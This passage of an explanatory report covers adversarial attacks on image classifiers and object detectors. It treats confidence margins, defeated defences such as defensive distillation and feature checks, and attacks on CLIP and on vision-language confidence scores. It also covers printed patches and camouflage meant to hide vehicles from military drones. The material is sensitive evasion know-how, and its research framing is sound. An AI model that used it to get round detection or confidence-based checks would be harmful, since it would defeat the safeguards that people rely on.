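| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.007 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.993 |
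| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 0.99995 |

At a margin of 10, the classifier gives the wrong class a probability close to 1, even with a thousand classes. The formula agrees with experiments in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), which reports almost 100% confidence in the wrong class at a margin of about 10 if the attack is strong enough.

Making the error more confident requires a larger change, but often not a much larger one. In the tank example, passing a confidence threshold of 0.9 requires a logit of 2.2 and therefore a change of 0.0084 per pixel, or about two brightness levels instead of one. A threshold of 0.99 requires between three and four levels. A person would be unlikely to notice any of these changes.

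Attackers also have reason to want a margin when there is no confidence threshold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out that without a margin ($\kappa = 0$), any further slight change may restore the original label. Compressing or resizing the file before classification could do this by accident.

If a defence gives low confidence to the pictures from a minimum-change attack, that may only reflect where the attack stopped. This problem arose in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), which tested a network with two checks, one on confidence and one on whether the picture's inner features resembled the training data. Pictures from an attack with $\kappa = 0$ passed the feature check but failed the confidence check. The researchers then raised the margin $\kappa$ to 5, but none of the new pictures passed the feature check. The feature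 check made the margin harder to reach, at least for this attack, though a better search might have found pictures that pass both checks.

Another defence, defensive distillation, looked strong because it disrupted the calculations that earlier attacks relied on. Engineers train a second network to imitate the outputs of a first one, dividing all logits by a large temperature during training. When they then remove the temperature, the logits become very large. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total size of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. The confidence is then so close to 1 that a computer often rounds the gradient to zero, and attacks that follow the gradient fail. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner calculated the gradient from the logits instead of the confidence and succeeded on every picture they tried.

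### Confidence on errors in 2014

The fast gradient sign method has no stopping rule. It takes the whole step even if a tenth of it would have changed the label, so it often lands well past the boundary. The first measurements by Goodfellow and colleagues show this:

| Network | Pictures | Step ε | Wrong answers | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer softmax | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
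| Deep network (maxout) | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Deep network after adversarial training | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Radial basis function (RBF) network | Handwritten digits | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Deep convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 96.6% |

A step of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits. The networks are also tiny by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but two of the comparisons are still useful. Adversarial training removed most of the errors but left the remaining ones at 81% confidence. An abstention threshold of 0.7 would probably have let many of those through.

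The RBF network misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but with almost no confidence. Such a network responds strongly only to pictures close to a stored example, and its outputs don't have to add up to 1, so it can give every class a low score. However, it is poor at recognizing anything that differs from the stored examples. Its average confidence on unaltered digits was only 60.6%, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions that both resisted attack and fitted the training data well.

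### Pictures that show nothing

A network can be highly confident about a picture that shows no real object. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, which altered pictures at random and kept a new one whenever the network gave some class a higher confidence than it had for any earlier picture. The algorithm needed only the network's scores, not access to its internals.

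In every run against a network for handwritten digits, the algorithm took under 50 rounds to produce unrecognisable pictures that the network classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of photographs, was harder to fool. When the algorithm changed pixels one by one, which gives pictures like television static, the median confidence after 20,000 rounds was 21.59%, though pictures for 45 classes reached 99%. When it built pictures from regular patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns contained a distinctive part of the object, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

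Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier divides all possible pictures among its classes. The region it assigns to "baseball" extends far beyond any photograph of a baseball, and pictures deep inside that region can get very high confidence. They tried to fix this by retraining classifiers with an extra class for fooling pictures. On ImageNet, the median confidence of newly bred pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On digits, newly bred pictures still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

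*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) found a similar weakness in a newer network. It altered ordinary photographs so heavily that a second network could hardly recognise any of them, yet the network under attack gave the intended label every time with a confidence of 1.0. A rule based on softmax confidence caught none of these pictures, while a check on how far the network's inner features lay from those of normal pictures (the Mahalanobis distance) caught nearly all. But in a separate test on another network, an attack that took this check into account cut its detection rate from 43% to zero.

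### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of a common type of network, built from weighted sums and ReLUs, approaches 100% on almost any input as one scales the input up. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of this type divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

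Take an input $x$ and multiply all its values by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are finite in number and each is convex, the line cannot keep leaving one region and entering another. Beyond some point it stays in a single region, and there the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ contains the weights for that class in that region and $a_k$ is the constant. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax share approaches 1.

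For example, suppose the logit of "tank" is $0.5\alpha$ and that of "truck" is $0.3\alpha + 1$. "Tank" then leads by $0.2\alpha - 1$. With only these two classes, its softmax probability is 50% at $\alpha = 5$, 73% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 50$. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because it divides the logits by a fixed number, so an input further out still reaches the same confidence.

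The theorem applies only to networks built from piecewise linear parts, such as ReLUs, convolutions and ordinary pooling, which excludes the attention layers in a transformer. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in the outermost region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect nearly every trained network to meet. The result holds for almost every direction, because two classes could tie exactly in the rest.

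For pictures, the theorem's most important condition is that $\alpha$ can grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit lowers confidence. They scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the clipped images.

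The theorem therefore explains why a network doesn't automatically become doubtful about strange inputs. It doesn't explain errors from small perturbations, since those pictures remain close to real photographs. For these, Hein and colleagues have separate measurements, made with 80 steps of projected gradient descent. The changes went up to 0.3 per pixel for the digits and 0.1 for the other pictures:

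| Pictures | Average confidence, unaltered | Average confidence, attacked | Attacked, after special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.854 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.999 | 0.863 |

The special training takes noise pictures, searches near each one for a version that the network classifies with high confidence, and trains the network to assign equal probability to every class for that version. It never uses attacked photographs, so the drop in the last column is a side effect. Even after the drop, confidence was nearly useless for spotting attacks on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.512, where 0.5 is guessing. Before the special training, the AUROC was 0.034, which means attacked pictures nearly always had higher confidence than unaltered ones.

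### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

According to *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), attacks typically make networks overconfident. Individual errors can still be less extreme than the averages above. In the paper's example, a standard network labels a photograph of a Samoyed dog "Eskimo" (a similar breed) with 76% confidence after a change of about 8 brightness levels.

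Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a vision-language model, in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*. CLIP turns a picture and a set of captions, such as "a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers and picks the caption whose list is most similar to the picture's. It can therefore label things it wasn't specifically trained to recognize, which would be attractive to an army with few photographs of an enemy's missiles.

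The team attacked CLIP on 16 sets of pictures with full access to the model, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, average accuracy fell from 64% to 4%. The team measured doubt by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few labels. On most of the 16 sets, entropy fell under this attack and two others, so CLIP was more certain about the altered pictures than about the originals. These attacks can make the model more certain because they push it towards a wrong label and can keep pushing after the label has changed.

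Lu and colleagues then retrained CLIP so that its outputs for an attacked picture, including its confidence, stay close to those for the original. This restored much of the uncertainty lost under attack and raised accuracy under the same attack to 31%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 54%.

The repair worked badly on the satellite images in the collection, which show types of land use:

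| Average or set | CLIP, unaltered | CLIP, attacked | Retrained, unaltered | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 sets | 64.5% | 4.1% | 54.2% | 31.4% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 42.7% | 0.01% | 19.3% | 2.4% |
| Aircraft types | 20.2% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 3.2% |

Lu and colleagues attribute the low satellite result to how little satellite images resemble the ordinary photographs that CLIP learned from. But the figures are also low for the aircraft pictures, which are ordinary photographs. These two rows matter more to a military buyer than the average does. In both, the retrained model lost about half of its accuracy on unaltered pictures and gained a few correct answers under attack.

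### Attacks without access to the network

Nearly all of these confidence figures come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker has a copy of the network. An enemy without a copy has to compute the change on a substitute network and hope it also works on the real one, or send the real one many pictures and record its outputs.

Attacks built on a stand-in model are much less likely to succeed when the attacker needs one particular wrong label than when any wrong label will do. In RAND's test on CIFAR-10, where any wrong label counted as a success, the black-box attack caused almost as many errors as the white-box one. The attack in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), which allows more than small pixel shifts, produced a chosen label 85.5% of the time with full access to a modern transformer. On other networks, the same pictures produced that label at most 1.4% of the time.

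A larger margin can make up for some of the loss. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks for handwritten digits on separate halves of the data, then computed attacks on one and tested them on the other. The success rate rose steadily with the margin $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at about 20, or at 40 against a network with defensive distillation. An attacker with a stand-in network thus has good reason to aim for extreme confidence on it. But digits are an easy case, and the success rate depends only on the label the second network chose, not on how confident it was.

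In the older experiment, Nguyen and colleagues took pictures bred on one ImageNet network and showed them to a second network of the same design that had started from different random weights. The second network gave the same label 64% of the time, but both networks were at least 99% confident in it for only 6% of the pictures. When the labels matched, the first network was nearly always more confident. With digits, the networks agreed on 46% of the pictures, and both were at least 99% confident on 27%.

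*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tested attacks on the confidence score rather than the answer, and found a similar gap between attackers with full access to the model and those working from a different one. With full access, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.655 to 0.287, but with pictures computed on another model it fell only to 0.571. With 600 queries that returned the model's score, it fell to 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. An abstention threshold is therefore likely to catch more errors caused by an enemy who has only a substitute model than by one who has captured the system and can query it hundreds of times per picture.

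## Patches and painted patterns on real vehicles

Painting a vehicle gives less control over the pixels that reach a classifier than editing an image file does, because those pixels also depend on the ink, the light, the angle, the distance and the camera. Some computed patterns still work under these varying conditions. But the best-known evidence that a printed pattern can cause a confident wrong label comes from 2017 tests with a banana and a toy turtle. The vehicle tests of 2025 and 2026 mostly used model cars, and they measured whether a detector still found the car, not whether a classifier confidently mislabeled it.

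### What printing and filming change

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha and colleagues, whose printed decals had no detectable effect when seen from above, measured the gap by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median colour error was 14.4 units, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average. The team then computed one decal from the colours the printer could produce and another from an idealised set. The printable decal did better against some networks and worse against others, so limited inks are not a serious obstacle if the designer allows for them.

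Colours that change afterwards are a bigger problem. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes splinter-like patterns in fixed sets of military colours. When the researchers kept the computed shapes but used a different set of colours, most of the effect disappeared. They did not test mud, dust or fading, but all three also change colours.

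Fine detail is lost with distance. The decal in the September 2026 study by Shrestha and colleagues was 2 m wide and 256 cells across. At 5.6 cm of ground per pixel, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide, and each pixel averages about seven cells in each direction. Any detail finer than that becomes a uniform blur.

In simulation, the decal had a 69% success rate against a network that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel when the camera was almost directly overhead at heights of 19–30 m. The rate fell to 18% at 30–40 m and 4% at 50–63 m. Averaged over all heights, it was 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of the vertical and zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day made less difference, with rates between 11% and 17%.

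### Computing one pattern for many views

A pattern computed for a single photograph often stops working when the camera moves slightly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by computing the pattern over many simulated views at once. Their program draws random combinations of angle, distance, lighting, camera noise and printing error, works out how the object would look under each, and adjusts the pattern to improve the average result. If $x'$ is the pattern, $v(x')$ is one simulated view of it and $y^*$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, the goal is

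$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\bigl[\log P(y^* \mid v(x'))\bigr]$$

Suppose one pattern makes a classifier give "truck" a share of 0.99 from the front of a tank and 0.01 from the side. The average logarithm is −2.31. A second pattern gets 0.6 from both views, for an average of −0.51. The search ranks the second pattern higher because the logarithm heavily penalizes a near-total failure in any view.

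The formula also keeps rewarding higher confidence after the label has changed, so a pattern made this way should tend to cause confident errors in the views where it works. To hide a vehicle, the designer instead lowers the detector's score for it across all the views.

A pattern that has to work in many pictures is weaker than one made for a single picture. Shrestha and colleagues tested both kinds on 24 simulated pictures, using the network that outlines vehicles. Patterns computed separately for each picture, in printable colours, succeeded on all 24, while their general-purpose decal succeeded on 10. But a general-purpose pattern does even worse if it is trained without varied conditions. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a clothing pattern that hid people from a detector in 93% of digital test pictures. Without training at several sizes, the rate was 59%.

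Athalye and colleagues found that fooling a classifier from a wider range of views usually requires a more visible change to the surface. This matters little for military paint. A more serious limit for an attacker is that the simulation used to design the pattern covers only the conditions its designers thought to include.

### Patterns that impose a false label

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and a standard image classifier labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the new picture "toaster" with 99% confidence. If the classifier had been set to abstain below some confidence threshold, any threshold that accepted "banana" would also have accepted "toaster".

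This is a clear case of a confident error caused by a physical object, but it is only one scene, and the attackers had full access to the classifier. The sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright. It had some effect on a phone app that the team had not used to compute the pattern, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues also ran a larger digital test, pasting patches at random positions into 400 photographs for each patch size. The computed patches produced the label "toaster" far more often than a picture of a real toaster did. In this test they counted labels and did not measure confidence.

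*Adversarial Patch* attributes the sticker's effect to the classification task. A classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so a sticker only has to be the most prominent thing in it. The paper predicts that an object detector would label the sticker "toaster" and still label the other objects correctly. If that is right, a sticker beside a tank would not hide the tank from a detector. A sticker that a detector labels "tank" could still be useful to an enemy as a flat and very cheap decoy.

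The turtle that a recogniser took for a rifle involves the object's own surface. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed it with a computed colour pattern, made a baseball in the same way, and took 100 photographs of each from many angles:

| Object and intended label | Intended wrong label | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

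The classifier recognised unaltered copies of both objects every time. It was a 2015 network that was 78% accurate on ordinary photographs, and the team had full access to it.

These figures are shares of labels. Athalye and colleagues show the confidence for some example pictures but don't give an average, so we can't calculate how many of the 98 wrong answers about the turtle would have passed a threshold of 0.9. The 82 "rifle" answers may well have been confident, because the search was designed to raise the probability of that label. It did nothing to raise the probability of the labels the other 16 photographs received, so an abstention rule might have caught a larger proportion of those.

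### Patterns that make a vehicle disappear

Most vehicle studies test ways to stop a detector from finding the vehicle. They usually report average precision (AP), the single-class version of the mAP score in RAND's tests. AP depends on the order of the boxes' scores, not their values. Suppose a detector scores ten vehicles at 0.9 and its false boxes at 0.2 or lower. If paint lowers the vehicles' scores to 0.25, AP stays at 1 because every vehicle still ranks above every false box. But with a detection threshold of 0.3, the detector would no longer show an operator any of the vehicles.

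A fall in AP therefore shows that a pattern disrupted the detector, but not how confident the detector remained. This limit applies to two related tests on 1:24 model cars. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, computed a pattern for the whole body of an Audi. In simulation, it cut the AP of YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, from 0.90 to 0.02. For five detectors not used to compute the pattern, AP fell to between 0.06 and 0.28.

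They then printed the pattern, put it on the model cars and photographed them. The detector did better on the photographs than on the simulated pictures, and the pattern was least effective from low angles. The team had seen the same weakness in simulation and attributed it to the tyres, which the pattern doesn't cover and which make the car easier to detect when the camera is near the ground. In the photographs, the AP also fell with distance. Liang and colleagues think this was probably because the detector gets worse at longer range, not because the pattern gets better.

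In March 2026 much of the same team tested that pattern again, along with a new one. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, took about 1,200 photographs of a 1:24 car for each pattern, at distances of 20 to 50 cm and in three kinds of light. The detector was again YOLOv3:

| Light | AP, unpainted | AP, 2025 pattern | AP, 2026 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Normal | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
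| Low | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.28 |

The older pattern was nearly useless in low light. The newer one, which the team had computed over many lighting conditions, worked much better. But it reduced AP to only 31% of the unpainted car's level in the photographs, compared with 4% in simulation.

The new pattern's result can't be explained only by the car being covered in a busy pattern, which might confuse a detector a little. In the same test, a computed pattern from 2022 lowered the average AP only to 0.83. The choice of detector matters more. In simulation, Lou and colleagues tried their pattern on two larger, newer detectors that they hadn't used to compute it. The AP fell from 0.90 to 0.74 for one and from 0.94 to 0.67 for the other. The pattern is therefore less of a threat to an army with a modern detector than the YOLOv3 figures suggest, at least until an enemy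 computes a pattern for that detector.

Another test from March 2026 does report confidence. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, describe it in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. They projected the patterns onto unpainted, 3D-printed vehicle models 180 mm long in near darkness, then photographed them with a phone from close to the projector. Each pattern therefore had to work from only one position, and there was no glare, dirt or weather.

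All 15 photographs counted as successes because the vehicle's score stayed below the detection threshold in each one. But the thresholds were unusually high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the ground-level ones. Some of the "hidden" vehicles may have scored as high as 0.7. The number of photographs is also small. Even if they were independent, 15 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 82%.

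Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, used a 1:18 factory-made model car and photographed it at various angles and distances. They computed their pattern on several detectors at once, so that it would be more likely to work on others. In the results, which date from May 2026, a success means that the detector's confidence in the correct class fell below 50%:

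| Detectors attacked | Success in simulation | Success on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to compute the pattern | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Other transformer networks | 80.0% | 70.6% |

The team attributes the loss of about ten points mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. The success rates on unfamiliar detectors are more interesting, since an enemy often won't have the exact detector a drone carries.

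But the definition of success combines several outcomes. It includes a car that the detector labels "boat" with 0.9 confidence, a car that it labels "car" with 0.45 confidence, which might go to an analyst, and a car that it misses without alerting anyone. Liu and colleagues report confidence in the correct label, which doesn't show whether the detector assigned a wrong one instead.

Yan and colleagues define a successful evasion as either disappearance, where no confident box remains near the person, or misidentification, where a box remains but has another label. They warn that lowering the score for "person" is not enough if an accurately placed box still gives the person away. Although they distinguish the two outcomes, their success rate counts both together.

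Their targets were people, not vehicles. A drone filmed someone in a printed shirt and trousers, and the team calculated the success rate at several confidence thresholds, which is more informative than a single figure. They report that the pattern stayed effective outdoors as the wearer's pose and distance changed. In the digital tests, its success rate ranged from 93% on the detector used to compute the pattern to 40% on YOLOv3.

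The Fraunhofer patterns, published in June 2026 like the clothing study, have only been tested digitally. On computer-generated pictures of clothed people, the best set of colours lowered the AP to 0.26, from 0.70 for random patterns in the same colours. The fall therefore comes from the computed shapes and not simply from wearing camouflage. Printing and filming the patterns remain future work.

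Of the recent tests, the September 2026 study of roof decals gives the most reason to doubt that patches work. Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs from above, with and without the decal. In 21 pairs, the vehicle appeared the same size as a real one seen from a height within the range they had simulated. The detector found the vehicle in every photograph in these 21 pairs. Its confidence was on average 0.024 lower with the decal, but only 0.003 lower when one camera position was excluded.

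The only success came from a photograph taken from the equivalent of a lower height than the team had simulated. The vehicle's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356, below the team's threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would still have reported the vehicle.

They also compared each computed decal with an ordinary decal of the same size, a check that many studies leave out. In simulation, one detector lost 5.3% of vehicles under the computed decal and 4.9% under the ordinary one. The difference was at most 2.6 percentage points for all four detectors. Without such a comparison, a success rate may partly measure the effect of sticking any large object on a roof.

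### Scores just below the threshold

An abstention rule applies only to the boxes that a detector reports. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a vehicle scored at 0.51 may go to an analyst as a doubtful case, while one scored at 0.49 is missed without any warning, even though the detector's confidence in the two was nearly the same.

An attacker's search gains little by pushing the score far below the detection threshold. Shrestha and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both used goals that stop penalising a pattern once the response falls below a set level. In the simulated examples shown in the roof decal study, the vehicles that went undetected had scored between 0.57 and 0.90 without a decal and between 0.42 and 0.49 with one. The threshold was 0.5, so the vehicle that began at 0.57 had to lose only about 0.07 to go undetected. Vehicles that are already hard to recognise, because of shade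 or an awkward angle, are therefore the easiest to hide.

The projector test shows how much depends on the threshold. Fang and colleagues picked the thresholds that gave the best balance of misses and false alarms on ordinary pictures. The last column below applies the thresholds used in earlier examples instead, 0.3 for detection and 0.7 for abstention:

| Photographs | Threshold in the test | Scores with the pattern | Outcome at 0.3 and 0.7 |
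|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aerial, coloured like the ground nearby | 0.948 | Below 0.22 | Silent misses |
| 5 aerial, coloured like a typical object in the scene | 0.948 | Below 0.55 | Silent misses or cases for an analyst |
| 3 at ground level, coloured like the surroundings | 0.806 | Below 0.71 | Mostly silent misses or cases for an analyst |
| 3 at ground level, coloured like a typical object in the scene | 0.806 | No detection | Silent misses |

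At the lower threshold, only seven of the 15 are certain to be silent misses, so the success rate of 100% could be as low as 47% with the same photographs and scores.

Lowering the threshold can recover painted vehicles, but it also adds false boxes. If going from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 40 false boxes for every painted vehicle it recovers, an analyst has to check 41 boxes to find one more vehicle. That might be worth it for a missile launcher but probably not for a supply truck. An attacker who knows the new threshold can also design a pattern to keep the vehicle's score below it, though the pattern then has to reduce the score further.

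None of these vehicle tests reports the detector's confidence when it gave a wrong label. Any scores they give are for the correct label, "car" or "vehicle", so they can show that confidence in the correct label fell but not that the detector gave a false label with high confidence. The evidence that physical patterns can cause confident false labels still comes mainly from experiments with classifiers, such as the sticker experiment.

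### From model cars to full-size vehicles

Testing on models has a sound geometrical basis. An object of length $L$ at distance $d$ fills

$$L_{\text{px}} = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera measured in pixels. Dividing both $L$ and $d$ by 24 changes nothing. A 1:24 car at 20 to 50 cm therefore looks as large as a real car at about 5 to 12 m, and the angles are the same too.

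Those distances suit a camera on another car better than one on a drone. A drone with a long lens could record as many pixels of a vehicle from much further away, but with haze and vibration that a tabletop test doesn't have. Shrestha and colleagues say their scaling argument leaves out how the material reflects light, the surface finish at full size, the air between camera and vehicle, and the movement of the aircraft. They state that their results don't support any claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

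Some of the differences could favour a full-size pattern. Ink that spreads by 1 mm on a 1:24 model blurs the pattern as much as a 24 mm error on the real car, and a sign printer is much more accurate than that. A pattern that fails on a toy might therefore still work on a real vehicle.

The number of photographs can also be misleading. Lou and colleagues took 1,200 photographs per pattern from many angles, but all show a small car and were tested on one detector. They give a good estimate of how the pattern performs on that car but little evidence about other vehicles. The roof decal test has too few photographs to measure a small effect. Its researchers estimate that it would take about a hundred usable pairs to distinguish their simulated success rate of 12.1% from zero.

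The few tests on full-size vehicles gave mixed results. RAND's patches failed to hide a Jeep, while Woo and Lee's roof patches sharply lowered an older detector's score. The model tests make it more plausible that a well-designed pattern could work on a real vehicle, in good light and against a detector the attacker has studied. But their success rates of 66% to 73% come from a model of a civilian car and from detectors that anyone can download and practise on, so they are not an estimate of how often a painted truck would escape detection by a military drone.

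## Decoys, camouflage nets and dazzle paint in war

Soldiers hang nets, inflate rubber tanks and paint stripes on trucks, usually without knowing what software will process the pictures. They rarely compute a deception against a particular neural network. By early December 2026 the war in Ukraine had produced many photographs of such methods, but no public figures for how a military classifier scores them. TNO, FOI and Fraunhofer IOSB, the Dutch, Swedish and German institutes that study camouflage, don't appear to have published scores on full-size decoys or netted vehicles. The proceedings of SPIE, the optics society that publishes much of this research, don't contain any either. The closest measurements are of people in camouflage suits and of scale models.

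Armed forces used these methods against human observers long before drones. In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle paint, high-contrast shapes that made it harder for a submarine crew to judge a ship's range and course, as Newdick (2026) recounts in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. In the Second World War the Allies used dummy equipment to mislead Germany about where the D-Day landings would take place. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO claimed to have destroyed more than 100 Serbian tanks and 200 armoured personnel carriers. Other estimates were much lower, and reporters found the remains of decoys made of wood and canvas.

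### Striped trucks

Pictures of Russian trucks with vivid white stripes appeared on social media around the end of May 2026. Newdick identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks painted with either fairly straight zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls. Both patterns covered even the wheels and tyres. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Ukraine was sending drones against supply vehicles up to 200 km behind the front at the time.

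Newdick infers the purpose of the stripes, writing that the paint "appears designed" to confuse machine vision and that its effectiveness remains to be seen. Nobody has published strike rates for striped and plain trucks on the same roads, or the scores that any drone's software gave them.

The stripes could help only at certain stages of an attack. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. With the US-made Hornet drone, which reportedly costs $6,000, the operator picks an object that AI may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. One operator could supervise several such drones at once, and may never look at a striped truck that the software fails to flag. But if the operator is already watching the video, the stripes make the truck easier to notice. Newdick likewise argues that the paint makes sense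 only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see the truck, even through a camera.

The paint may also do little against an infrared camera, especially at longer wavelengths. According to an expert comment in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, the paint's effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, whether the drone has a thermal camera, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

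The evidence for an older trick is slightly better. Russia began laying old tyres on the wings of its bombers in about August 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that with tyres on the wings, many computer vision models "have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore gave no figures, and "difficulty" could mean a missed plane, a low confidence score or a wrong label.

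### What "out of distribution" leaves open

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that dazzle paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the classifier's training images. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, said patterns missing from a drone's database "would certainly have an effect on the performance of the detector", but neither researcher described a test.

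Humphreys is probably right about the training images, but that isn't enough to predict what the software will output. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), he says that an AI that sees a striped truck "may not realize what it is looking at", which suggests a low confidence score. But a network can also give unfamiliar pictures very high confidence scores, as the US Air Force's missile recogniser did when the viewing angle changed.

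The outcome also depends on how the software turns logits into scores. A softmax classifier divides a total of 1 among its classes. Many detectors instead give each class a separate score, $1/(1+e^{-z})$ for a logit of $z$, so all the classes can score low at once. Suppose a plain green truck produces logits of 4 for "truck", −1 for "car" and −2 for "launcher". The table shows three ways in which stripes might change them, with a detection threshold of 0.3 and an abstention threshold of 0.7:

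| Invented effect of the stripes | Logits: truck, car, launcher | Softmax classifier | Detector with separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, −1, −2 | "Truck" at 0.99 | "Truck" at 0.98 |
| All logits fall by 5 | −1, −6, −7 | "Truck" at 0.99 | Silent miss: "truck" scores only 0.27 |
| Only "truck" falls | −0.5, −1, −2 | "Truck" at 0.55; an analyst looks | "Truck" at 0.38; an analyst looks |
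| "Truck" falls and "launcher" rises | −1, −1, 4 | "Launcher" at 0.99 | "Launcher" at 0.98 |

The truck could be equally far out of distribution in the last three rows. When all the logits fall by the same amount, the softmax classifier still labels the truck correctly and confidently, while the detector misses it.

Stripes can make a detector give a confident wrong label only if they raise its score for a wrong class. COCO, a public collection of photographs used to train many detectors, includes zebras, so a drone maker who adapts such a detector may start with a zebra class. A purpose-built military detector presumably has no class for striped objects, so stripes seem more likely to cause a low score or a miss than a confident wrong label, but only a test could confirm this.

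### Measured scores on people in camouflage

The closest published measurements concern people, not trucks. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, a study partly from TNO, pasted a picture of a person into photographs of Dutch scrubland and an Amsterdam street. They gave the person either a suit in one average colour or a suit with a fractal pattern, using colours from one of the two scenes. They then recorded how confidently YOLOv4-tiny, a small public detector, reported a person:

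| Suit | Average confidence in "person" |
|---|---|
| One average colour | 0.85 |
| Fractal pattern | 0.55 |
| Colours from the other scene | 0.77 |
| Colours from the same scene | 0.63 |

These averages combine low scores with misses, because Van der Burg and colleagues counted each missed person as zero. An average of 0.55 could mean that the detector scored everyone at 0.55, and an analyst would then check them all. But the average would also be about 0.55 if the detector scored 58 people in 100 at 0.95 and missed the rest, and then an analyst would check nobody. The experiment couldn't produce a confident wrong label, because the team had set the detector to report only people.

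One result is relevant to dazzle paint. The fractal suit in scrubland colours had strong contrasts that broke up the outline of the body. The detector did badly on this suit at close range, but at longer range its scores were similar to those for a plain suit. Against the street background, the detector's confidence even rose with distance. The likely reason is that the pattern blurs as the person gets smaller in the picture.

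If the same holds for trucks, stripes would protect a truck least when a drone is searching from far away. But Newdick thinks the paint is meant for the search rather than the final approach. However, a stripe on a truck is much wider than a patch on a sleeve, so it would stay visible from farther away.

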